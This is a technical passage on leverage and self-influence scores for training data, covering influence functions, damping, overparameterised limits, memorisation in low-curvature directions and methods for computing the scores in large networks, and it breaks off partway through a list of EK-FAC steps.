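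The derivative also treats the label as continuous, as if it could move from 1 to 0.99, but real labels can only flip. If the label at x = 10 flipped from 1 to 0, the loss there would jump from almost zero to about 10, and the coefficient would change substantially. So a wrong label can do harm even at a point with low logistic leverage.

Leverage in logistic regression also depends indirectly on the labels, because its weights depend on the fitted probabilities, which depend on every training label, including the point's own. The output gradients in a neural network depend on the labels too, through the trained parameters. Leverage is completely independent of the labels only in models that are linear in their parameters and fitted by least squares.

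### Earlier definitions for nonlinear models

Statisticians defined leverage as a derivative more than thirty years before the GLS. *Robust Analysis of M-Estimators of Nonlinear Models* (Neugebauer, 1996) describes two measures that Roy St. Laurent and Dennis Cook proposed for nonlinear least squares. "Generalized leverage" is the change in the fitted values, divided by b, when one observed value is changed by b and the model is refit. "Jacobian leverage" is the limit of this ratio as b goes to zero. With squared loss, the Jacobian leverage of a point for its own fitted value equals the GLS.

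St. Laurent and Cook (1992), in *Leverage and superleverage in nonlinear regression*, found that this leverage can exceed 1, which is impossible in a linear model. They called this superleverage. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ predicts cos θ for one measurement and sin θ for another, so the pair of fitted values lies on a circle of radius 1. If the observed values are 0.5 and 0, the closest point on the circle is (1, 0). Raising the second observed value from 0 to 0.01 moves the closest point to about (1, 0.02). The second fitted value moves twice as far as the observation, so the leverage is 2.

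The Gauss–Newton version gives a leverage of 1 here because it leaves out the term −rⱼ∇²fⱼ, which halves the Hessian in this case. If the first observed value were 2 instead of 0.5, the observations would lie outside the circle, the term would double the Hessian, and the leverage would be 0.5. If the observations lay on the circle, the residuals would be zero and the two versions would agree. In *Leverage, local influence and curvature in nonlinear regression*, St Laurent and Cook connect this agreement in general to what they call the effective residual curvature of the model.

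The ratio of the change in the fitted value to the change in the observed value also depends on the size of the change, as SAS's *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics* notes for nonlinear regression in general. In the circle example, raising the second observed value from 0 to 0.5 moves the fitted value to 0.71, a ratio of 1.41, while raising it to 1 moves the fitted value to 0.89, a ratio of 0.89. In linear regression the ratio would be the same for every change. Neugebauer also criticises Jacobian leverage for failing to identify multiple leverage points, the masking problem that affects ordinary leverage.

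Wei, Hu and Fung (1998), in *Generalized Leverage and its Applications*, extended the derivative definition beyond least squares to a broad class of estimators that includes maximum likelihood. (They also call it "generalized leverage", but they mean the derivative, not the finite change.) *Influence diagnostics in Birnbaum-Saunders nonlinear regression models* (2009) gives their formula as

GL = D (−L̈_θθ)⁻¹ L̈_θy.

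Here D contains the derivatives of the expected responses with respect to the parameters, L̈_θθ contains the second derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameters, and L̈_θy contains its mixed derivatives with respect to parameters and observations. If the training loss is a negative log-likelihood, −L̈_θθ is n times the Hessian H. The i-th diagonal entry of GL then reduces to the GLS of point i, measured in the units of the expected response. So the 2026 closed form for the GLS is a special case of the 1998 result, which Dorseuil and colleagues don't cite.

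Later work has added variants. *Regression Model for Speckled Data with Extremely Variability* (2024) uses both this generalized leverage and Pregibon's version. It simplifies the generalized leverage by replacing the observed second derivatives with their expected values. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) defines a leverage for general Bayesian models and shows that it equals hᵢ in the linear model.

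### How a point affects its own loss

The loss-gradient score answers a different question, namely how much worse the model would do on a training point if the point had not been in the training set. The first-order answer comes from the influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* derives it by giving the point a little extra weight ε, so that the parameters minimise the average loss plus εℓ(zᵢ). The gradient at the new minimum must again be zero:

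∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(zᵢ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + g = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g. The point's original weight in the average is 1/n, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n. This moves the parameters by approximately H⁻¹g/n and changes the point's own loss by approximately

gᵀH⁻¹g/n.

This is positive whenever g isn't zero and H has only positive eigenvalues, as expected, since a model usually does worse on a point it hasn't been trained on. Koh and Liang measure the effect of adding weight to the point, which lowers the loss, so their formula has a minus sign and no 1/n, but neither difference changes the ranking by absolute value.

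For linear regression with loss r²/2, substituting g = −rx and H = XᵀX/n gives r²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, or

first-order rise in own loss = rᵢ²hᵢ.

For logistic regression, g = (p − y)x and the loss-gradient score is (p − y)²xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x. Dividing this by Pregibon's leverage gives (p − y)²/(p(1 − p)), which is the model's odds against the observed label. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.5, the odds are 1 and the two scores are equal. At 0.99 the loss-gradient score is about a hundredth of the leverage, and at 0.01 it is 99 times the leverage.

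Two training points with the same input have the same leverage, even if one is labelled correctly and the other incorrectly. But if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the mislabelled point's loss-gradient score is 9,801 times as high as the other's. The ratio of the loss-gradient score to leverage averages exactly 1 over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The loss-gradient score can therefore be read as leverage multiplied by how surprising the label is.

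Koh and Liang tested whether the loss factor matters. They trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and calculated the influence of training images on the loss at a test image, with and without the factor for the training image's own loss. Without it, many images with almost no influence appeared to have a large effect. The model already classified these images confidently, so removing them would have changed little. Self-influence concerns a training image's effect on its own loss rather than on a test image's, but it includes the same factor, squared.

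### Prediction error times predictive variance

Between the output-gradient score and the loss-gradient score lies a third quantity, the change in the model's output at a point when the point is removed. To first order, it is rᵢhᵢ in linear regression. The three differ only in the power of the residual:

- the sensitivity of the fit to the observed value is hᵢ
- the change in the fit when the point is removed is rᵢhᵢ, in the direction away from the observed value
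- the rise in the point's loss is rᵢ²hᵢ

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, give a Bayesian interpretation of the middle one. In Bayesian statistics, a fitted model is a probability distribution over the parameters, built by multiplying a prior by the likelihood of each example. Dividing by an example's likelihood removes that example. In linear regression, this means subtracting xᵢxᵢᵀ from XᵀX and xᵢyᵢ from Xᵀy. Solving for the coefficients again then gives the exact leave-one-out fit. The Memory-Perturbation Equation applies the same step to other models and training algorithms, where the result is approximate.

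For many common models, it leads to

change in output ≈ vᵢeᵢ, with vᵢ = ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f/n.

The prediction error eᵢ is the model's prediction minus the label. The other factor, vᵢ, is the approximate variance of the model's output at the point, given the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. Nickl and colleagues sum the losses instead of averaging them, so their version has no 1/n. In linear regression with noise variance σ² and no prior, the variance of the fitted value is σ²hᵢ, so leverage is that variance divided by the noise variance. According to the equation, a model is most sensitive to examples that it predicts badly and is uncertain about.

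Nickl and colleagues checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining, on three datasets with a different network for each. Ranking the examples by estimate gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the actual change in prediction. Most examples had almost no effect, and a small fraction accounted for most of the large changes. They also used vᵢeᵢ to estimate the leave-one-out loss for different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. This estimate matched the loss on separate test data almost perfectly. These results support the product formula as a practical approximation, at least for networks of this size. They don't test vᵢ on its own, since the estimate always includes the error.

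### The matrix in the middle

The scores so far have used the Hessian H as the matrix between the gradients, but the definition of self-influence uses Q. With squared loss, replacing H with Q in the output-gradient score drops only the curvature term. The replacement changes the loss-gradient score more, because the residuals then enter the matrix as well.

With φ = g = −rx and λ = 0, Q is the average of rⱼ²xⱼxⱼᵀ, and

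SI(zᵢ)/n = rᵢ²xᵢᵀ(Σⱼ rⱼ²xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹xᵢ.

This is the leverage of row i in a matrix whose rows are rⱼxⱼ, the inputs weighted by their residuals. These leverages lie between 0 and 1 and sum to the number of parameters p. The score rᵢ²hᵢ has neither property. If every residual doubles, rᵢ²hᵢ quadruples, while the leverage of the weighted rows stays the same. If one residual grows while the others stay fixed, rᵢ²hᵢ grows without limit, but the leverage of the weighted row can only approach 1, because the point's gradient also enlarges the matrix it is measured against.

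The two scores rank the points in roughly the same order when the training set is large and the size of the residuals is unrelated to the inputs. The sum of rⱼ²xⱼxⱼᵀ is then close to σ²XᵀX, so the leverage of the weighted row is about rᵢ²hᵢ divided by the constant σ².

The simplest choice is to set Q = I. The loss-gradient score is then the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖², which equals r²‖∇f‖² for the loss r²/2. One step of gradient descent on a single example, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −ηg and so lowers the loss on that example by about η‖g‖². In TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, self-influence is a sum of such terms over training. Nickl and colleagues derive the plain gradient as the appropriate measure of sensitivity for stochastic gradient descent. For algorithms that rescale the gradient before each step, such as Adam, they recommend rescaling the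 measure in the same way.

Leaving out the inverse matrix makes the score quick to compute, but the score then depends on the units of the features. The wood beams' features are a constant, specific gravity and moisture content, and moisture makes up about 99% of ‖x‖². Beam 4, the light and dry beam with the highest leverage, has a ‖x‖² of only 80, compared with 124 for beam 1 and 99 for beam 6. Multiplying by r² gives scores of about 25 for beam 1 and 20 for beam 6. If moisture were recorded in units a hundred times larger, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.26, and beam 6 would come first.

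### Ranking the wood beams

The beam example also shows how much the choice of score matters for a fixed model and dataset. All the figures below come from the same linear fit, with loss r²/2.

| Score | Beam 4 | Beam 1 | Beam 6 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage, h | 0.604 | 0.418 | 0.148 | 4, 1, 6 |
| Change in own fit, first-order | 0.101 | 0.186 | 0.067 | 1, 4, 6 |
| Change in own fit, exact | 0.256 | 0.319 | 0.078 | 1, 4, 6 |
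| Rise in own loss, first-order (r²h) | 0.017 | 0.082 | 0.030 | 1, 6, 4 |
| Rise in own loss, exact | 0.076 | 0.193 | 0.038 | 1, 4, 6 |
| Leverage of residual-weighted rows | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 1, 4, 6 |

Beam 4 ranks first by leverage and last by r²h. Some of that difference is justified, because beam 4's strength agrees fairly well with the other beams and the loss-gradient score is meant to reflect that. But ranking beam 4 below beam 6 is an error in the approximation, because the exact rise in loss is twice as large for beam 4.

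The error comes from the factor 1 − h. When a point is removed, its residual grows from r to r/(1 − h), so the exact rise in its loss is

(r²/2)[(1 − h)⁻² − 1] = r²h × (1 − h/2)/(1 − h)².

The first-order score leaves out the last fraction, a correction of 1.3 for beam 6, 2.3 for beam 1 and 4.5 for beam 4. Including it moves beam 4 back above beam 6.

The reason is that a point's influence increases as its weight falls. Nickl and colleagues show that once a point has lost a fraction ε of its weight, its fitted value changes at a rate of rh/(1 − εh)² as more is removed. For beam 4, the rate rises from 0.60r at full weight to 3.9r at zero weight. The exact change is the average rate over the whole range, 1.53r, whereas the influence function uses the starting rate throughout.

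A higher leverage h also lowers the expected value of r², which is σ²(1 − h) under independent noise. The first-order score r²h therefore has expected value σ²h(1 − h), which peaks at h = 0.5 and falls to zero at h = 1. Points with leverages of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected score, 0.09σ², but their expected exact rises in loss are 0.11σ² and 4.95σ², respectively.

A low first-order loss-gradient score can thus mean either that a point is harmless or that the model has fitted it so closely that no residual remains. This ambiguity is minor when there are many more examples than parameters, because nearly all leverages are then small. It becomes serious as the number of parameters p approaches the number of examples n, because the average leverage, p/n, approaches 1. In least squares, correcting for it takes no extra computation, since h is already known, and Monari and Dreyfus apply the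 same correction to small networks.

### Is self-influence equivalent to leverage?

Li and colleagues claim that self-influence is equivalent to leverage. Whether this is true depends on which gradient is used as φ. Their main text uses the gradient of the network's output, while their appendix on implementation uses the gradient of the loss.

With output gradients, squared loss and no damping, self-influence is n times the point's leverage in the linearised network. With loss gradients, it is n times the leverage of the residual-weighted rows. This is still a leverage algebraically, but unlike classical leverage, it depends on the point's own label. The table above shows that the two versions can rank points differently even in a simple linear regression.

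Their experiment on mislabelled images suggests that they computed the version with the label. They corrupted 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, trained only the last layer of a network on top of fixed features, and reported that self-influence separated corrupted from clean examples with an AUROC of 0.970, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this setting, the gradients of the network's raw outputs depend only on the images, so changing a label changes neither those gradients nor Q. If the labels to corrupt were chosen at random, a score based on those gradients would do no better than chance. The score behind the 0.970 must therefore have used the labels, as the loss gradient in the appendix does.

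The output sometimes depends on the label. For problems with several classes, Park and colleagues define the output in TRAK as the log-odds of the correct class, so the label determines which quantity they differentiate. A score built on that gradient can respond to a wrong label even though it contains no residual.

The distinction also affects Li and colleagues' explanation of their result. They argue that mislabelled points lie in sparse regions of feature space, where self-influence is high. That can be true of loss gradients, because a wrong label produces a large gradient in an unusual direction, but it needn't be true of the images. Labelling a typical photograph of a frog "truck" doesn't make the photograph less typical or change its classical leverage in a regression on the network's features.

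## Damping, and models with more parameters than examples

Computing self-influence requires the inverse of Q, but in neural networks Q is often nearly singular because the training gradients hardly vary in most directions. If there are more parameters than examples, the gradients don't vary at all in some directions, so Q has no inverse. Damping gives a stable inverse, but it also changes the scores, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking.

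### Dividing by small eigenvalues

The principal directions eₖ of the training data are the eigenvectors of Q, and the eigenvalues are sₖ + λ, where sₖ is the mean square of the data along eₖ. In this notation, the earlier sum over directions is

SI(z) = Σₖ cₖ²/(sₖ + λ), with cₖ = eₖᵀφ(z).

Without damping, a tiny component can dominate this sum. A component of 1 along a direction with sₖ = 1 adds 1 to the score, while a component of 0.01 along a direction with sₖ = 10⁻⁶ adds 100. Overestimating the second component by 0.001 would raise its contribution from 100 to 121. Directions with very small sₖ are common in practice. In the networks that *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* trained to imitate fluid simulations, a few eigenvalues are large and most directions are nearly flat.

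Damping multiplies each term of the undamped sum by sₖ/(sₖ + λ). This factor is close to 1 where sₖ is much larger than λ, one half where they are equal, and close to 0 where sₖ is much smaller. Raising λ gradually undoes the whitening. When λ is much larger than every sₖ, the divisors sₖ + λ are all close to λ, so the score is roughly ‖φ‖²/λ, which ranks points by their ordinary length.

The example with sₖ equal to 4 and 0.04 shows what this does to a ranking.

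| Damping λ | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (0, 0.6) | Score of (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 7.2 |

At λ = 1, the point (2, 0) scores 4/5 = 0.8 and (0, 0.6) scores 0.36/1.04 = 0.35. This reverses their undamped order, and the switch happens near λ = 0.35. The points (0, 0.6) and (6, 0) are equally unusual relative to the data and have the same score without damping, but at λ = 1, (6, 0) scores about 20 times as high.

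Damping also makes the score depend on units again. If we measure the second feature in units a tenth of the size, (0, 0.6) becomes (0, 6) and the feature's mean square rises from 0.04 to 4. With λ = 1, the point's score rises from 0.35 to 36/5 = 7.2. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the features.

### Ridge leverage and the effective number of parameters

The damped score is still a leverage, but for a different model. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients to least squares. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the n training feature vectors, and let b minimise

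‖y − Φb‖² + nλ‖b‖².

The solution is b = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀy, so the fitted value at point i changes with its own observed value at the rate

hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹φᵢ = SI(zᵢ)/n.

This is the ridge leverage. It exactly measures a point's control over its own fit if training used this penalty. If someone adds λ afterwards only to make Q invertible, the score applies to a more strongly regularised model than the one that was trained.

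The ridge leverages sum to

Σᵢ hᵢ = Σₖ sₖ/(sₖ + λ),

which statisticians call the effective number of parameters. Each direction counts as a whole parameter if the data vary much more than λ along it, and as almost none if they vary much less. In the two-dimensional example, the total is 2 without damping, 1.49 at λ = 0.04 and 0.84 at λ = 1. The average self-influence of the training points equals this total, so a threshold set at twice the average has to move with λ.

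The exact deletion formulas also hold with damping. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) proves that the leave-one-out residual is still rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) in kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression written in terms of the inner products between points. Nickl and colleagues express the change in the fit as the prediction error times the variance of the prediction after the removal. That variance is hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) in this notation. Both results keep the total penalty nλ fixed when a point is removed and write it as a single constant, so with 50,000 examples, λ = 0.01 here corresponds to 500 there.

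### Why every leverage becomes 1

Leverage scores become hard to tell apart even before the number of parameters p reaches the number of examples n. In the formula that Dorseuil and colleagues derived for Gaussian inputs, hᵢ = h̄/(V + h̄), V averages n − p and h̄ is a squared distance that averages p. With n = 1,000 and p = 10, a typical point has a leverage of about 0.010, and a point at twice the squared distance has about 0.020. With p = 990, the two leverages are about 0.990 and 0.995.

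Once p is at least n and the n feature vectors are linearly independent, the difference disappears. When p > n, ΦᵀΦ has no inverse, so the proof starts with a positive λ and lets it shrink. Let K = ΦΦᵀ, the n × n matrix of inner products between the training points. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(ΦᵀΦ + nλI)Φᵀ = Φᵀ(K + nλI).

Moving the two inverses across and multiplying by Φ on the left gives

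Φ(ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀ = K(K + nλI)⁻¹.

The ridge leverages are the diagonal entries of the left-hand side. Because the feature vectors are independent, K has an inverse, and as λ goes to zero the right-hand side becomes KK⁻¹ = I. Every training point then has leverage 1 and self-influence n. The model can fit any set of labels exactly, so changing a point's label changes its fitted value by the same amount, whether the point is typical or unusual.

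Using loss gradients instead of output gradients doesn't help. Squared loss multiplies each output gradient by the point's residual, so the vectors remain independent as long as no residual is zero, and mislabelled and correctly labelled examples all score n. This explains why experiments often restrict the features. Li and colleagues, for example, used only the last layer's 5,130 parameters to search for mislabelled images. With 50,000 examples, the average leverage couldn't exceed about 0.10.

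### What still separates the points

The leave-one-out residual remains informative when every leverage is 1, but the usual formula for it, rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), becomes 0/0. The matrix K gives a way round this. With damping, the vector of residuals is

y − K(K + nλI)⁻¹y = nλ(K + nλI)⁻¹y,

and in the same way 1 − hᵢ = nλ[(K + nλI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ. The factor nλ cancels in the ratio, so λ can go to zero:

yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎ = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

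*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives this formula for the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest coefficients among those that match the labels exactly.

The denominator has a geometric meaning. Let K₋ᵢ be the matrix K without row and column i, and let kᵢ hold the inner products of φᵢ with the other points. The standard formula for inverting a matrix in blocks gives

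1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = ‖φᵢ‖² − kᵢᵀK₋ᵢ⁻¹kᵢ.

The subtracted term is the squared length of the part of φᵢ that a weighted sum of the other points' feature vectors can reproduce. The remainder, dᵢ², is the squared distance from φᵢ to their span, the set of all such weighted sums. The labels can affect this distance only through the features.

Three examples with three features show how the two quantities differ. The first two points are nearly identical, and the third points in a different direction.

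| Feature vector | Leverage | dᵢ² | Leave-one-out residual, labels 1, 1, 1 | Leave-one-out residual, labels 1, −1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| (1, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The distance is largest for the third point, which has no neighbours to predict it. The leave-one-out residual reflects the contradiction when the first two points have opposite labels. To fit point i in addition to the others, the coefficients must move by |yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎|/dᵢ. This change is 0.5 for the isolated point but 20 for the second point when its label contradicts its neighbour's. Memorising a wrong label among close neighbours therefore requires a large change in the coefficients, although the point's undamped leverage is the same as every other point's.

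A little damping brings part of this information back into the leverage itself. For small λ, the formula for 1 − hᵢ gives

hᵢ ≈ 1 − nλ/dᵢ²,

so ridge leverage ranks the points by their distance from the span of the others. In the example with nλ = 0.0001, the leverages are about 0.990 for the first two points and 0.99998 for the third. With loss gradients and squared loss, rᵢ²dᵢ² replaces dᵢ², and the label counts again. But the scores crowd together just below n, where small errors in Q⁻¹ can rearrange them. The ratio hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) is easier to read, because it is roughly dᵢ²/(nλ) and has no ceiling.

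For a neural network, all these formulas describe the linearised model, which uses gradients as features. They are exact for that model but not for retraining the network.

### Training points and new points

A training point contributes to Q, which keeps its self-influence at or below n. A new point doesn't. If φ⊥ is the part of its feature vector outside the span of the training data, every sₖ along that part is zero, so

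SI(z) = ‖φ⊥‖²/λ + the contribution from inside the span.

Suppose there are 1,000 training points, λ = 0.0001, and a new point has length 1 and is orthogonal to the span of the training points. Its score is 10,000, ten times the maximum possible for a training point. If we add the point to the training set and keep the total penalty the same, its leverage is 10/11 and its score drops to about 910. Training and test scores therefore aren't directly comparable, and a threshold chosen on training points will flag far too many test points.

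*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* makes deliberate use of the high scores of new points. It shows that

SI(z) = det(Q + φφᵀ)/det(Q) − 1,

where the determinant measures the squared volume that the data span. With λ = 0, adding the point (0, 0.6) to the two-dimensional example in this way raises the determinant from 0.16 to 1.6, a tenfold increase, which matches its score of 9. A text that opens up a direction missing from the pool multiplies the volume enormously, and the method selects it for that reason.

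Li and colleagues treat the same inflation as a correct warning, since a model has no evidence about directions its training data never covered. But they cap a test point's score at twice the largest training score to keep extreme points from dominating their stability bounds. The cap is reasonable for that purpose, but it would work poorly for ranking unfamiliar inputs because all points above it get the same score.

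### Choosing λ

For feature vectors of length 1, the recommended λ in the text-selection method is far below 1/p, and the value used in practice is 1/(100p). The mean squares sₖ of such vectors sum to 1, so if the data covered every direction equally, each sₖ would be 1/p and each text would score about p. With λ = 1/(100p), a text in a completely new direction scores 100p. For features of other lengths, the equivalent λ is a hundredth of the average sₖ. A λ this small suits a method designed to emphasize directions the data lack, but it doesn't show that the scores predict the effect of retraining.

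Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested different values of λ by training 50 models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the summed influence scores of each subset ranked the models' outputs correctly. For one version of influence functions, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the rank correlation. TRAK, which uses no damping by default, became more sensitive to λ as the number of projected gradient dimensions grew. With 8,192 dimensions it did badly at low λ, but the extra dimensions improved the results when λ was well chosen. Park and colleagues could not explain why more dimensions sometimes made TRAK worse, and too little damping now looks like the reason.

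No simple rule based on the eigenvalues worked everywhere. Wang and colleagues tried setting λ to the eigenvalue at a fixed quantile, from the 10% to the 90% point, and no single quantile did well in all six of their test settings, which differed in the data, the model or the projection of the gradients. Their own rule needs no retraining. For a test gradient with components cₖ, let

tₘ = Σₖ cₖ²sₖ/(sₖ + λ)ᵐ and ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃).

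The ratio ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the divisors sₖ + λ vary widely across the directions that matter for the test point, and it approaches 1 as damping makes them more equal. The rule is to choose λ so that ξ averages 0.5 over a set of test examples. The resulting λ worked clearly better than no damping and was often close to the best value. The theory gives only a sufficient condition for more damping to help, so the 0.5 is an empirical choice. Targets of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

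In the two-dimensional example, with (2, 0.2) as the test gradient, this rule gives a λ of about 0.08. The point (0, 0.6) then scores 3.0 and (2, 0) scores 0.98. Setting λ to a hundredth of the average sₖ would give 0.02, and the scores would be 6.0 and 1.0, respectively. The two values of λ differ by a factor of four but produce the same ranking.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the choice of damping matters. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) inverted the Hessian exactly and found that small changes in damping altered the influence scores a lot. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping λ from 0.005 to 0.1 on small two-layer networks and found that its new method predicted the effect of removing groups of examples about equally well throughout. Ordinary influence functions were somewhat less stable.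 However, that range covers only a factor of 20, and if most of the eigenvalues are well below 0.005, it misses the region where damping matters most.

These experiments all concern influence on other predictions, and none of them ranks training points by self-influence at several values of λ. In the closest evidence, *Make Every Example Count* (2023) compared self-influence rankings of language data between training runs that differed in initialisation, data order or batch size. It reported that the rankings were stable enough for finding outliers, with the last layers more stable than the first, but this doesn't show whether rankings are stable when λ changes. It is therefore worth computing a self-influence ranking at several values of λ before relying on it. This takes little extra computation once the eigenvectors are known, because only the divisors change.

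### Memorised examples and low-curvature directions

Damping matters most for memorised examples if they lie in the directions it suppresses, and there is a simple reason to expect that they do. Suppose only one of 50,000 examples has a component along some direction, of size 1. Then sₖ is 1/50,000, and without damping that direction adds 50,000 to the example's score, which is the maximum. A direction in which every example has a component of size 1 adds only 1. With λ = 0.01, the two contributions are about 100 and 0.99, so damping removes most but not all of the gap.

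Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved in some directions, yet those directions are flat on average over the dataset, because each example has its own. They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, by deleting the low-curvature parts of the weights in three layers. Word-for-word recitation of a set of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On historical quotations, recitation fell to 16.1%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

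Deleting the directions affected more than the recitation of text. Arithmetic scores fell to 66–74% of their original level, and recall of facts without a source text fell to 74–86%, while logical reasoning barely changed. If the same holds for gradients, an example with high self-influence may be one that taught the model a rare but useful fact.

Results for images depend on what the network memorised. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a small network until it classified everything correctly. They kept only the part of one layer's weights that lay along its highest-curvature directions. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, but the network recognised fewer than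 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions.

Mislabelled photographs gave a less clear pattern. Merullo and colleagues had found that deleting low-curvature weights from a vision transformer trained with 10% random labels cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. Bernstein and colleagues also corrupted 10% of labels, and keeping the top directions of the first layer did recover some of the true labels. But when they measured each example's contribution to the curvature along each direction of that layer, the ratio between mislabelled and clean photographs was the same throughout. By that measure, dividing by small eigenvalues shouldn't favour the mislabelled ones, and damping shouldn't hide them. The measure weights the possible labels by the model's probabilities and doesn't use the recorded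 label, so a loss-gradient score could still separate the two groups through the residual.

The choice of data for the curvature matrix Q also mattered. In a layer near the end of the network, Bernstein and colleagues separated mislabelled from clean examples much better when they computed Q from clean examples alone. Self-influence normally uses the whole training set for Q, including the mislabelled examples, and someone searching for wrong labels doesn't yet know which examples to leave out.

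## Computing the scores for large models

The self-influence formula uses the inverse of Q, which has one row and one column for every feature. A network with 5 million parameters would have a Q with 25 trillion entries, so nobody computes the formula as written for a model of that size. The alternatives range from exact but slow methods to approximations that work for billions of parameters, and some of the approximations change the ranking of the training points.

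### Direct inversion

Let d be the number of features in φ. Each of the n training points adds a d × d matrix of products to Q, so building Q takes about nd² operations. Inverting it takes about d³, and scoring all the training points takes about another nd².

This quickly becomes impossible as models grow. Among the models that *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses to benchmark attribution methods, the logistic regression on handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so Q takes up about 250 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Q would take up 48 gigabytes for the three-layer network, which has 110,000 parameters, and 93 terabytes for the ResNet-9 image classifier, which has 4.83 million.

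When there are fewer examples than parameters, it takes less computation to get the exact ridge leverages from the diagonal of K(K + nλI)⁻¹, where K is the n × n matrix of inner products between the training gradients. This takes about n²d + n³ operations. K would need 100 megabytes for the 5,000 training images in the ResNet-9 experiments, but 4 terabytes for a million examples.

### Conjugate gradient

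Conjugate gradient is an iterative method that multiplies a vector by an inverse matrix without storing either matrix. Dorseuil and colleagues use it to compute their Generalized Leverage Score. For a model with m outputs, let J be the m × d matrix whose rows are the output gradients at one point. The algorithm solves

(H + λI)Z = Jᵀ

for Z, and JZ/n is then the matrix of scores for cross-entropy or the loss r²/2. Each iteration only needs the product of the Hessian H with a vector v. To get it, automatic differentiation computes the gradient of the training loss, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the result again. Memory use is proportional to md instead of d².

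The method is slow because every iteration goes through the whole training set. Running T iterations for one point takes about Tnmd operations, and the time needed to score all n points grows with n². Dorseuil and colleagues allowed up to 100 iterations per image and compared scores on 128 images. Scoring all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at that limit would take the equivalent of 5 million passes through the data. Deng and colleagues found that conjugate gradient took too much computation even for their ResNet-9 with 5,000 training images and 500 test images.

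The method also requires every eigenvalue of H + λI to be positive, so λ must be larger than the magnitude of any negative eigenvalue H still has after training. If the algorithm starts from zero, stopping it early underestimates self-influence, because its estimate of φᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹φ rises towards the correct value with every iteration. The error is usually largest for points in low-curvature directions, which take longest to converge.

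Arnoldi iteration keeps only the directions with the largest eigenvalues. This makes it a poor choice for self-influence, since the directions it drops can add the most to the score.

### Using only the last layer

If φ contains only the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights, the matrix is small enough to invert directly. With squared loss, the score is ordinary leverage on the learned features, which are the inputs to that layer. Computing it takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations, where d is the number of learned features, regardless of the number of outputs, m. With cross-entropy, Dorseuil and colleagues give the operation count as nm²d² + m³d³.

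For CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, which has 513 learned features including the constant, the calculation takes about 13 billion operations with squared loss and 1.5 trillion with cross-entropy. Either takes seconds on a modern graphics processor. In a language model, m is the size of the vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 100,000 possible tokens, the last layer alone has 410 million weights, so the exact cross-entropy score is again impractical to compute. Leverage on the 4,096 features is still easy to compute, but it is no longer the exact score for the model's own loss.

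Last-layer scores also leave out a point's effect on the features, although on CIFAR-10 they tracked the results of privacy attacks about as well as full-network scores did.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

For networks with billions of parameters, a common choice is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is gaᵀ, summed over tokens if the example is a text. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC builds on, assumes that a and g vary independently. The layer's curvature then depends on only two small matrices, the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each of these has 4,096 rows, whereas the layer's full curvature matrix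 has 16.8 million.

Computing self-influence with EK-FAC takes four steps:

1. Run training data through the model and average aaᵀ and ggᵀ in each layer.
2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each pair, one from either matrix, gives an approximate principal direction for the layer's gradients.
3. Run the data through again and record the mean square of the gradients along each direction. This is the eigenvalue correction, which replaces the values that the independence assumption would give.
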